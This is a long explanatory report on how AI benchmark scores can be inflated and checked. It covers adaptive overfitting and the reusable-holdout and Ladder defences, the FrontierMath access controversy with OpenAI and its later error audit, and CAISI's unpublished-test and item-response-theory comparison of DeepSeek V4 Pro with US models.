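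For a 2,000-question test, the table compares this with submitting the same random lists and keeping the highest-scoring one. Because the lists are random, none of the gain reflects real ability.

| Lists submitted | Gain from keeping the best list | Gain from the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 2.2 points | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 2.8 points | 7.1 points |
| 500 | 3.4 points | 15.5 points |

The largest error across k submissions grows roughly as √(log k/n) when the choices are fixed in advance, but can grow as √(k/n) when they are adapted to earlier scores. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore raises the error by only about 40% for fixed choices, but can raise it tenfold for adapted ones, up to the limit of the scoring scale.

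AI developers do not normally submit random guesses, but they can also use a test as training feedback without seeing any of its questions. A developer does this when it keeps every change to a model that raises its score and drops every change that lowers it.

### Two ways to limit the leak

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, proposed a method for answering many queries about a hidden dataset. The evaluator needs two sets of the same kind of question, one open to the developer and one hidden. For each submission, it does the following:

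1. It calculates the score on both sets.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, to which it has added a little random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it reports the score on the open set, which the developer could already calculate.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, the developer has probably overfitted to the open set. The evaluator reports the hidden score with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
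5. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering and needs a new hidden set.

The noise limits how much any single hidden question influences the reported results, so the developer cannot learn much about any of them. The researchers tested the method on data with random labels, where no classifier could do better than 50% accuracy. With ordinary reuse of the hidden set, their procedure appeared to reach 63%, but with the new method the reported accuracy stayed near 50%.

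*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler method for competition leaderboards. The evaluator chooses a step size, such as one percentage point, and keeps a record of the best score so far. When a new submission beats the record by more than one step, the evaluator rounds the new score to the nearest step and publishes it as the new record. Otherwise, the evaluator publishes the old record again. If the record is 71%, a submission that scores 71.6% leaves it unchanged, and one that scores 73.2% raises it to 73%.

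The developer thus learns nothing from small random differences, which the majority-vote method needs. With a suitable step, the error in the record is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so even a large number of submissions adds little error. However, the error shrinks more slowly as questions are added, with the cube root of their number instead of the square root, and the leaderboard does not give an accurate score for every submission.

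Neither method fits a small test of a frontier model very well. Evaluators with a few dozen tasks can't add much noise or use fine steps without losing the result. The methods also limit only what a developer can learn from scores, so they don't help if the developer can read the questions because it owns them or logs them during testing.

### Why ImageNet and Kaggle showed little overfitting

Years of reusing the ImageNet image-recognition test inflated scores much less than the worst-case formula allows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images by following the original procedure. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed. If reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, each point gained on the old images corresponded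 to more than a point gained on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

Competitions on the data-science site Kaggle offer a more direct check. Contestants see scores from one hidden set during the competition, and a second set, used only once, decides the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared scores on the two sets in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

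Part of the explanation is that models resemble one another. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) showed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that ImageNet models agreed on far more images than their accuracy alone would predict, so testing another model added less chance of a lucky high score. This probably applies to variants of a language model too.

The older studies of ImageNet and Kaggle are good evidence that reuse need not ruin a large test, but weak evidence about small tests with private retries. ImageNet researchers usually reported results on 50,000 images, where the formula for 27 independent variants gives an inflation of less than half a point at p = 0.5. On a test with 40 tasks, such as Cybench, it gives about 16 points. Kaggle contestants also knew that a fresh test would decide the result, which discouraged them from chasing small gains on the visible leaderboard,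 whereas a developer that publishes a launch score may face no such test. ImageNet competitors mostly trained on a standard set of images, while a language-model developer can collect prompts from the test and train on similar ones.

### A simulation of public and private tests

Keeping questions private may also change what a test rewards. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) studied this in a simulated market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of customers. Each developer's model had six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge. Over 40 simulated months, developers divided their budgets between research, safety and products, while the evaluator scored their models on up to 13 benchmarks. Language models made the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator in some runs, and fixed rules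 made them in the others.

The researchers measured the gap between a model's published score and how well it served the customers whose needs were closest to the benchmark. They then compared a market with only public benchmarks to one with only private benchmarks. Each private benchmark rewarded a slightly different mix of abilities from its public version.

In the ten pairs of runs with language models, keeping the benchmarks private reduced the average gap on ten benchmarks and increased it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. With fixed rules and 50 runs per condition, it reduced the gap on nine. The clinical benchmark mainly rewarded knowledge, but its private version gave more weight to reasoning. Developers had invested more in reasoning because the other benchmarks favoured it, so their clinical scores rose even though customers were no better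 served.

This pattern disappeared when the team made the benchmarks private without changing the mix of abilities they measured, so the result depends on the assumption that private questions measure something slightly different. In the rule-based runs, over 90% of the change came from the new scoring weights and almost none from developers changing their behaviour. The simulation gives evaluators a reason to check that hidden questions cover the same abilities as the public ones. It did not test repeated submissions, and it is not evidence that secrecy harms real benchmarks.

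### Practical rules for evaluators

Singh and colleagues suggested allowing at most three private variants at a time and publishing every score permanently. For independent variants with a true score of 50%, keeping the expected inflation below one percentage point takes about 1,800 questions with three variants and 10,000 with 27. The strictest limit is one submission, as in the sealed exam that Cruz and Aji propose. Its organisers would publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted tasks so that others could check afterwards that nobody had changed them.

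Evaluators can make feedback less detailed by rounding scores to steps no smaller than the standard error, which is about two percentage points for 500 questions when the model answers half of them correctly. They can also withhold results for individual questions and report only clear improvements, as the Ladder algorithm does. But developers need details to fix dangerous faults, which is another purpose of pre-release testing. Evaluators can still provide those details by using two sets of questions, giving full results on one and using the other only for the final result.

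Once a developer has used a set of questions to choose a variant, the evaluator should retire that set and score the variant on a new one. Luck on the first set does not carry over, so the new score is free of selection bias. Votes cast on Arena after a model's release work in much the same way.

When the questions change, evaluators have to retest older models too. Singh and colleagues simulated a ranking of four models and changed the mix of tasks halfway through. When they withdrew one model before the change, the final order differed from the order with all four kept in, although no model's abilities had changed.

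## FrontierMath: who pays for, sees and replaces a test

Limits on repeated scoring do little if the developer already has the answers. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for the problems, owned them and could read most of the solutions, though many people assumed that only Epoch could see the problems.

### How the test works

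Epoch released FrontierMath in November 2024 because older tests such as GSM8k no longer separated the leading models. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that more than 60 mathematicians helped write it. The main set had 300 problems in three tiers, ranging from hard undergraduate questions to exploratory research at the level of an early doctoral student. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest tier might remain too difficult for AI models for several years.

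According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number, and software checks it. The model can run its own code while working and use up to a million tokens per problem. This format makes marking easy, but because models don't have to write proofs, they can get credit for a number they found by a shortcut or a lucky assumption.

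### OpenAI's access and the o3 score

The contributing mathematicians signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email about the problems or write them up in online editors. Most of them believed Epoch would keep the questions private and run the test itself, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2.0% (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention that OpenAI could see the problems.

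Contributors and others complained. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the LessWrong post that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Some of them had heard that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems, and has the questions and solutions for all but a holdout set.
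- The holdout set would have 50 problems. OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. Epoch was still finalising this set.
- Epoch may test any model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share questions or answers with anyone else.
- Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. It had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

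OpenAI had also agreed not to train models on the problems, but only verbally. Commenters urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributor answered that a written promise would not be very reassuring, since outsiders had no obvious way to check whether OpenAI had kept it. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by using them to compare experimental models. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

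The critics did not show that OpenAI had misused the problems, but outsiders could not rule out misuse from what OpenAI had published. OpenAI had run o3 itself, and the holdout set needed to check the score was unfinished. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on unseen problems.

Epoch's results later differed from OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems (180, compared with Epoch's 290). The difference is therefore not evidence that o3 benefited from OpenAI's access.

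### Tier 4 and the problems OpenAI could not see

OpenAI also commissioned a harder set of 50 problems, Tier 4, which was released on 11 July 2025. Most were written by professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each turned a few weeks of research into one question. The best score at launch was about 5%. Models had solved three problems in total, relying on correct assumptions that they had not properly justified. Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

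Epoch published two of the problems as samples. Of the other 48, it gave OpenAI 28 with their solutions and withheld the questions and solutions of the remaining 20. This allowed a direct check on whether access helped. Across two runs described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 shared ones (11%) at least once. If access had helped much, the model should have solved a larger share of the problems OpenAI could see. With only eight solved problems, though, a small advantage could easily have gone unnoticed, and the two groups may not have been equally hard.

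Epoch still has to send held-out questions to a developer's servers whenever it tests a closed model. It avoided this for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, by running the model through another company, but the runs had many technical errors. Developers of closed models can still agree not to look at the questions. When Epoch tested Google's system for mathematicians, Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of the 48 problems. The system had no limit on tokens, so its score is not directly comparable with those from Epoch's standard runs.

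### Errors in hidden questions

Many of the problems turned out to be faulty. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% contained errors, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In January 2026 it corrected two Tier 4 problems, one for a fault in the grading and the other for a fault in the question. OpenAI then noticed more errors than expected while testing its models, henry reports, and Epoch began an audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 searched for suspect problems, which mathematicians reviewed one by one.

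By May 2026 the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, released on 12 June, dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

| Part of the test | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. A model that solved every sound problem in the original Tier 4 and failed every faulty one would have scored 62%, so the old scores probably understated what the best models could do. Errors can also hide differences between models. Cruz and Aji cite a corrected version of GSM8k by Vendrow and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of mistakes on the original, but on the corrected version Llama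 made eight times as many as Claude.

Secrecy helps explain why so many errors lasted for 19 months. Outside mathematicians could not look through the problems, and Epoch could not show them the original 300 without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI's access put it in a good position to find errors, but a developer has more reason to report errors that lower its own model's score than errors that raise it. Epoch's audit reduced the risk of one-sided reporting by using models from two rival companies and leaving the decisions to mathematicians. It also showed hidden problems to both companies' models, with the usual risk that the companies would log them.

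Publishing the problems would not have guaranteed that someone found the errors sooner. One of FrontierMath's public sample problems was misstated until January 2026, even though several models had been correctly answering the question as written. SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit. An evaluator with a secret test can do some of the checking in advance by having a second expert solve each problem without seeing the answer. This is expensive when a problem takes a specialist several days, and even harder to do for classified government tests.

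### Saturation and what Epoch uses now

Scores on the corrected Tier 4 rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 reached 90.2%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

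OpenAI's access to some of the answers probably does not explain this result. Astra's score of 97.6% matches solving 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. If the score covers all 41, Astra failed at most one of the problems that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI.

Epoch has since turned to unsolved problems. For its FrontierMath: Open Problems collection, mathematicians propose questions that have resisted serious attempts, and an editorial board decides which are notable enough to include. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the collection includes only problems whose solutions a computer can verify.

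Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces the other new test, a set of 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that were still open in August. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, and gets one attempt with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

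Epoch can publish these questions, along with the code that runs the test, because there is no answer key to leak or get wrong. Anyone can check whether the Lean version of a question matches the original. The fixed list also makes failures visible. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint about AI companies' mathematical results: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

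Open problems have drawbacks as a test. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training, so Epoch plans to compare models only on problems that were unsolved when their training data ended. Writing a proof in Lean can also take much more work than finding it, so a model may have the right idea and still fail. An OpenAI model's 18-page proof about another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that was missing from the standard library. Four of the five models also scored zero, so the test cannot yet rank them.

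### Who controls each part of a test

"Independent" can refer to at least six things: who pays for a test, who writes it, who holds the answers, who runs the model, who may publish, and who decides when to correct or replace the questions. Some of these changed over time for FrontierMath.

| | Original set, at the o3 announcement | Tier 4, from July 2025 | Corrected Tier 4, from June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
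| Pays for the test | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Writes the problems | Mathematicians working with Epoch | Mathematicians working with Epoch | The same, with corrections after Epoch's audit |
| Holds the answers | Epoch and OpenAI | Epoch; OpenAI has 28 of 48 | Epoch; OpenAI has some |
| Runs the model | OpenAI for o3 | Epoch for its published results | Epoch for its published results; OpenAI also announced a score for Astra |
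| May publish | Epoch for scores, but it had needed permission to name OpenAI | Epoch for scores | Epoch for scores |
| Decides on changes | Epoch, with OpenAI commissioning harder problems | Epoch | Epoch |

The o3 score was hard to trust because OpenAI both had the answers and ran the model. Epoch could have made the score much more credible by running o3 on problems OpenAI had never seen, even with OpenAI's funding.

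A developer can pay for a test without controlling it. In July 2025 xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 on Tier 4. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and published the model's score of 2%, noting that technical errors had affected eight of the 48 problems. But OpenAI had funded the creation of a test, not a single run, and its contract gave it ownership, access and a say over disclosure. An evaluator that takes a developer's money therefore needs to settle those terms before anyone writes a question.

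### The sealed exam

The sealed exam that Cruz and Aji propose would work like this:

1. The organisers publish the rules, including budgets and the format of answers, but not the tasks or even the kinds of task.
2. Outside experts submit tasks. They may not enter a model in the same round. A small committee selects and checks the tasks, then freezes the set.
3. Developers commit to a final version of their model before anyone outside the committee sees the tasks.
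4. A separate team runs every model with the same harness. If it finds a scoring fault, it discloses the fault, fixes it and runs every model again.
5. The organisers publish the scores, followed by the tasks and the code.

Under these rules, OpenAI could not have chosen the test conditions or seen the answers before submitting o3. Mathematicians could have started looking for errors as soon as the results were out. The exam would still need a sponsor, and everyone would have to trust the organisers until publication.

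The main cost is writing new questions for every exam. One commenter on the LessWrong post used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. A cheaper exam with fewer tasks would be less reliable, because the ranking could depend on which abilities the committee happened to include. Nobody has yet run such an exam, and Cruz and Aji also expect that the lack of a track record will make it hard to recruit good task writers.

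Closed models are also difficult to test because developers are unlikely to hand over the weights of their best models, so the organisers would have to send the sealed questions to the developers' servers. They could repeat a few questions to see whether a model's behaviour changed during the exam, but they could not tell whether the developer was secretly using extra tools or a different model. Cruz and Aji would label these results as less certain than those for models the organisers run themselves, and this label would apply to most of the models that pre-release testing is meant for.

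An annual exam would also fit poorly with developers' release schedules. A model finished a month after the exam would have to wait eleven months or take a test that was already public. And organisers cannot safely publish every question. Cruz and Aji suggest delaying or partly redacting tasks that would help attackers, but then outsiders could not check some of the questions about the most dangerous abilities.

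## DeepSeek V4 Pro: comparing models on public and unpublished tests

An outside evaluator can check the scores a developer announces by running its own tests, including some the developer has never seen. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, did this in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can download and run. DeepSeek had already released the model, so the evaluation had no bearing on the release, but it shows how a government evaluator combines public and unpublished tests and where the method is open to dispute.

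### CAISI's tests and results

On 1 May, CAISI (2026) reported results for nine tests in five fields and described two as held out. One was PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. In it, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI committed to the whole suite in advance, so it could not drop tests on which V4 did well.

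For tests that required a model to work as an agent, CAISI used one simple harness for every model. The budget was one million "weighted tokens" on PortBench and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges, and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. Weighting is needed because a harness resends the record of earlier steps each time the model acts, so the same text counts as input many times. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, gives the formula:

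weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

An agent that wrote 100,000 tokens and read 300,000 different ones, but received 10 million in total through repetition, would use 369,000 weighted tokens.

CAISI ran V4 on servers it controlled, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check for installation errors, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

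| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (part estimated) |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
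| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All five | Ability score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI concluded that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its announcement, V4 looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

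DeepSeek's own view of V4 was more modest than its scores, and closer to CAISI's view than the contrast between two months and eight suggests. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. On DeepSeek's internal tests of agents, V4 only approached Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The company wrote that it built private benchmarks because standard ones often fail to reflect real use.

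### Why V4 fell so far on PortBench

GPT-5.5 leads V4 by seven percentage points on SWE-bench Verified but by 34 on PortBench. One possible explanation is that V4's training data included the public test or very similar tasks.

The US models' results make this hard to infer from the drop alone. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 73% on the public test and 41% on PortBench, almost the same as V4. Opus 4.6 was two points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 18 behind on PortBench. In CAISI's July results, Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8 scored six points higher than GPT-5.5 on the public test and 17 lower on the unpublished one. Strong models' scores seem to differ more on PortBench, wherever the models come from, and to depend on somewhat different skills.

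However, GPT-5.4 mini is an imperfect control. OpenAI had found that models from three US developers had memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified, so mini's public score may also be inflated. The comparison shows that a drop of this size is not unique to DeepSeek, but it does not show that V4's public score is free of inflation. PortBench also cannot measure how much, if at all, V4's public score is inflated, because it tests a different kind of work from the public test.

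V4 also did not consistently do worse on secret tests. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI's July report calls public. DeepSeek had not reported scores for FrontierScience or any of the three mathematics tests, yet V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all four. V4 was weakest at abstract reasoning and at long tasks that require an agent to use tools.

Some broader evidence suggests that public tests make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis, compared trends on separate sets of public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. According to the analysis, however, private tests may overstate the gap, because evaluators often run open models through other companies, whose software may contain faults. CAISI avoided that risk by hosting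 V4 itself, but reproducing a score on science questions would not necessarily reveal a fault in its own setup that affected only long agent tasks.

### How item response theory puts tests on one scale

CAISI combined nine tests into an ability score using item response theory, a method from school and psychological testing. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, from the record of which models solved which tasks. Averaging percentages would give a point on an easy test the same weight as a point on a hard one.

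CAISI used the simplest version. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with this probability:

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are then:

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds of success depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. The formula for these odds is the Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses, with a task in place of the second model. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

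CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times V4's (3^(460/200)). The July report describes the scale as a tenfold increase per 400 points, which would make the ratio about 14. The difference is probably due to rounding, since a tenfold increase per 400 points is a factor of 3.16 per 200.

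A fixed ratio of odds produces very different gaps in percentage points:

| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance, with odds 12.5 times higher | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 48 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

A small gap on an easy test can therefore reflect the same difference in ability as a large gap on a harder one. Real tests also mix easy and hard tasks, which shrinks the ratio calculated from average scores. If half of a test's tasks were trivial and half impossible, every model would score 50%. The average scores on PortBench, 78% and 44%, give a ratio of 4.5, and those on SWE-bench Verified give 1.5. Neither ratio by itself contradicts the estimate of 12.5, which applies to single tasks.

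The result also depends on how the evaluator weights the tests. CAISI gave each field equal weight, and each test equal weight within its field. If only the nine tests were counted, ARC-AGI-2 would make up a fifth of the total because it was the only test of abstract reasoning, while each of the three mathematics tests would make up a fifteenth. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar problem in a method that uses each benchmark's average score, where splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight. Under CAISI's rule, splitting a test would not change its field's total weight, but dividing a field into two would still change the ability scores.

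Item response theory can also reduce the number of hidden questions an evaluator needs. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions were enough to estimate a model's result if the evaluator chose each question based on the model's earlier answers. This cut the cost by 97–99%. For a closed model, the evaluator would also send fewer hidden questions to the developer's servers in each review.

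### Linking old and new tests

A change of test breaks the comparison between this year's models and last year's unless something connects the two sets of results.

Suppose all the tasks within each test are equally difficult, and an older model solves half the tasks on an old test and a quarter of those on a new one. Its odds of solving a task are 1 on the old test and 1/3 on the new one, so the new tasks are 200 points harder on CAISI's scale. A newer model that has taken only the new test solves three quarters of it. Its odds are 3, which puts it 200 points above the new tasks and 400 above the old ones, so it should solve about 90% of the old test.

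If no model had been run on both tests, an evaluator could not tell whether the newer model was strong or the new test was easy. Adding 500 points to the ability of every newer model and the difficulty of every new task would leave all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Tasks that appear in both tests can also link the two tests, as long as their difficulty stays the same.

Contamination can distort the link. Suppose the older model's 50% came partly from remembered answers and its real level was 25%. The new tasks would then be no harder than the old ones, so the newer model would be only 200 points above the old tasks. The faulty link would make its lead over an uncontaminated model that scored 50% on the old test look twice as large as it is. Using several linking models reduces the effect of one bad score, but it doesn't help if all of them have seen the old test.

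CAISI had to make this kind of link because its suite changed quickly. In December 2025, CAISI (2025) reported results for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking on eight tests. By May 2026, it had stopped listing four of them, including Cybench, and added five others. According to its July report, CAISI still uses results from six older tests to calculate ability scores. That calculation covered 15 tests and 35 models.

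The finding that V4 was similar to GPT-5 depends heavily on these links. Four tests, all public, appear in both the December and May reports, and V4 did better than GPT-5 on each one. It scored 74% against 63% on SWE-bench Verified, and was three to five points ahead on GPQA and two of the mathematics tests. If CAISI ran those tests the same way both times, other tests must have lowered V4's overall result to GPT-5's level. The most likely ones are PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, but neither report gives GPT-5's scores on them. Changes in prompts or budgets may also have raised the later scores. An outsider therefore cannot reproduce the eight-month estimate from the two published tables.

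Retesting older models to keep such links valid is easier with open-weight models because they stay available, while developers can change or withdraw closed models.

### What a single ability score hides

V4's ability score is 199 points below that of Opus 4.6, so its odds of success on a typical task should be about a third as high. Yet it beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests. A calculation that gives each model a single ability score cannot represent a model that is better at mathematics and worse at hacking, so it produces an intermediate score and treats the remaining differences as chance. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, similarly objects to describing the gap between open and closed models with one number, because it doesn't show which capabilities the open models have matched.

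A single score is still a reasonable summary if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found this for most of the benchmarks that developers use during the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text. A single score seems less suitable for safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that it took three factors to explain most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. The safety results concern behaviour, so they don't show how many factors a capability score needs.

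The simple formula also assumes that every task is equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. Adding another parameter lets the evaluator estimate how well each task does this. Without it, a faulty task that models pass mostly by luck affects the ability score as much as a sound one. CAISI chose the simpler version because it was easy to use and predicted results well. The formula also requires each answer to be marked right or wrong, but PortBench gives partial credit based on the share of hidden checks the rewritten program passes. CAISI has not explained how it fits these partial scores into the formula.

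For decisions about dangerous abilities, results in one field may matter more than the average. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4 matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on 70 short cybersecurity tasks. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for hacking. The institute has fewer tests of this second kind, so it considers that comparison weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

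### Objections to the comparison

The first objection is that CAISI is not neutral. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the centre probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the gap between US and Chinese models widening, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly steady. CAISI does present Chinese models partly as a security problem. In September 2025, it said that shortcomings in DeepSeek's models might put US national security at risk.

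Other estimates of the gap vary, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes V4's results as broadly consistent with a US lead of about seven months. CAISI's estimate of eight months is higher than both, but close to the Council's. CAISI also found that V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the US model closest to it in ability and price, on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs.

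Critics also object that V4 did worst on tests that only the US government can run. Only the government can run PortBench, but ARC-AGI-2 belongs to a private foundation, and CAISI describes its hacking test as public. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on both, so the gap does not depend on PortBench alone. Outsiders still cannot check PortBench for faulty tasks. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of the test, but its July report gave only a short summary.

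In response to the charge that it selected its tests, CAISI says it fixed the suite before seeing the results. This prevents it from discarding inconvenient scores, but it could still have chosen tests that it expected to favour US models. The May report also does not cite an earlier public copy of the list, so readers have to take the commitment on trust. The commitment does not cover the report's most striking chart. One half shows the tests that DeepSeek selected, and the other, according to its caption, shows tests from CAISI's suite on which V4 lags behind US models. The ability score is better evidence because it uses all the tests.

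The strongest technical complaint is about the harness. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 on SWE-bench Verified, using its own simple harness with a limit of 500 steps. CAISI measured 74%, and attributes its generally lower scores on this test to differences in prompts, harness and token budget. For Opus 4.6, DeepSeek's table lists 80.8%, and CAISI measured 79%. CAISI's conditions seem to have lowered V4's score by about seven points and Opus's by only two, although the margins of error are large enough that chance could explain much of the difference.

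CAISI used the same harness and budgets for all models so that the results would be comparable. However, the same harness can suit one model better than another, and a budget that is enough for one may stop another early. UK AISI acknowledges that its tests probably understate the performance of open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its methods to them. A correction of seven points would be much too small to close the gap on PortBench, but nobody has published results showing how much a different harness would help V4 there.

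### Later assessments: GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In its July report, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below even the older Opus 4.6.

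The six-month gap for GLM-5.2 does not show that Chinese developers had gained two months since V4, because CAISI had changed its tests. It had added ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, and no longer listed ARC-AGI-2 or any other test of abstract reasoning. V4 had done badly on ARC-AGI-2, so dropping it may have made Chinese models look closer to the frontier. The mathematics tests had also become nearly useless for comparing the best models, since all five models in the July table scored at least 95% on all three. CAISI noted that scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt supplied by Z.ai.

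Later that month, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had begun offering the model on 16 July and planned to release the weights, an irreversible step, by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, before the weights were released, though the institutes did not say they meant it to influence Moonshot's decision.

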